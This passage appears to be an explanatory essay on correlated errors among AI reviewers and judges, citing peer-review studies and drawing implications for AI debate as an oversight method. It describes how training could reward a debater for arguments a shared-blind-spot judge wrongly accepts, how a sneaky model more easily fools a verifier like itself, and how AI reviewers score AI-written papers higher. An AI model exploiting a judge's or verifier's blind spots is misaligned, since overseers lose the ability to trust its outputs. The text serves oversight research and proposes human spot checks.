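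Averaging several reviews removes much of the random variation. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers could be significantly more consistent than human ones. But consistent reviewers can still be wrong. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, three of the six AI reviewers rated at least 96% of the papers as worth accepting, though ICLR had accepted only 27.4% of its submissions.

Averaging also can't remove errors that the judges share. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) compared up to eight models from different families with human reviewers on 1,404 conference papers. A single model agreed with human scores about as well as another human did, but eight models together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors, and even the models' combined reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses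 that humans raised.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how far more AI judges could help. If one AI reviewer is as accurate as one human, and human errors are independent, *n* AI reviewers whose errors have an average correlation *r* are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

human reviewers. For eight models to be worth 2.4 to 3.0 humans, *r* must be between about 0.24 and 0.33. Even an unlimited number of such models would then be worth only three or four humans.

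Letting the models discuss papers didn't solve this. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read each other's reviews, but not closer to the human ratings. Mueller and colleagues also asked nine AI systems to make the final decisions. All nine disagreed with the conference's decisions on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. These results measure agreement with people, who also make mistakes, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been correct judgements.

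Shared errors are common outside peer review too. Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that such overlap mostly reflects some questions being harder than others. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the typical correlation between models to about zero. That would mean the models have no special blind spot in common, but they would still tend to fail together on the hardest questions, which are the ones people want to use debate for.

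If a judge misses 30% of flaws, adding an equally accurate judge with independent errors would reduce this to 9%, while adding one that misses the same flaws would not reduce it at all. In a debate, training would make matters worse, because it rewards Alice for finding arguments that the judge wrongly accepts. If Bob shares the judge's weakness, he won't challenge those arguments either. Alice may not intend to deceive and may not notice the error. Adding stakes wouldn't help, because Alice would almost never lose them on these errors.

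Similar writers and judges already show signs of this problem. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), every AI reviewer tested gave AI-written papers higher average scores than human-written ones. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the model it was checking, the verifier stopped becoming harder to fool. They suspect that a sneaky model can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A much smaller verifier worked better, but one 10,000 times smaller than the solver was apparently too weak to check the solutions.

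An overseer who adds AI judges therefore has to choose them partly because they make different mistakes from the debaters, and which company made a model is a poor guide to this. It would be safer to have people judge a random sample of debates, including ones where Bob raised no objection, and compare their verdicts with those of the AI judges. This could reveal errors that all the AI systems share, as long as people can recognise them.
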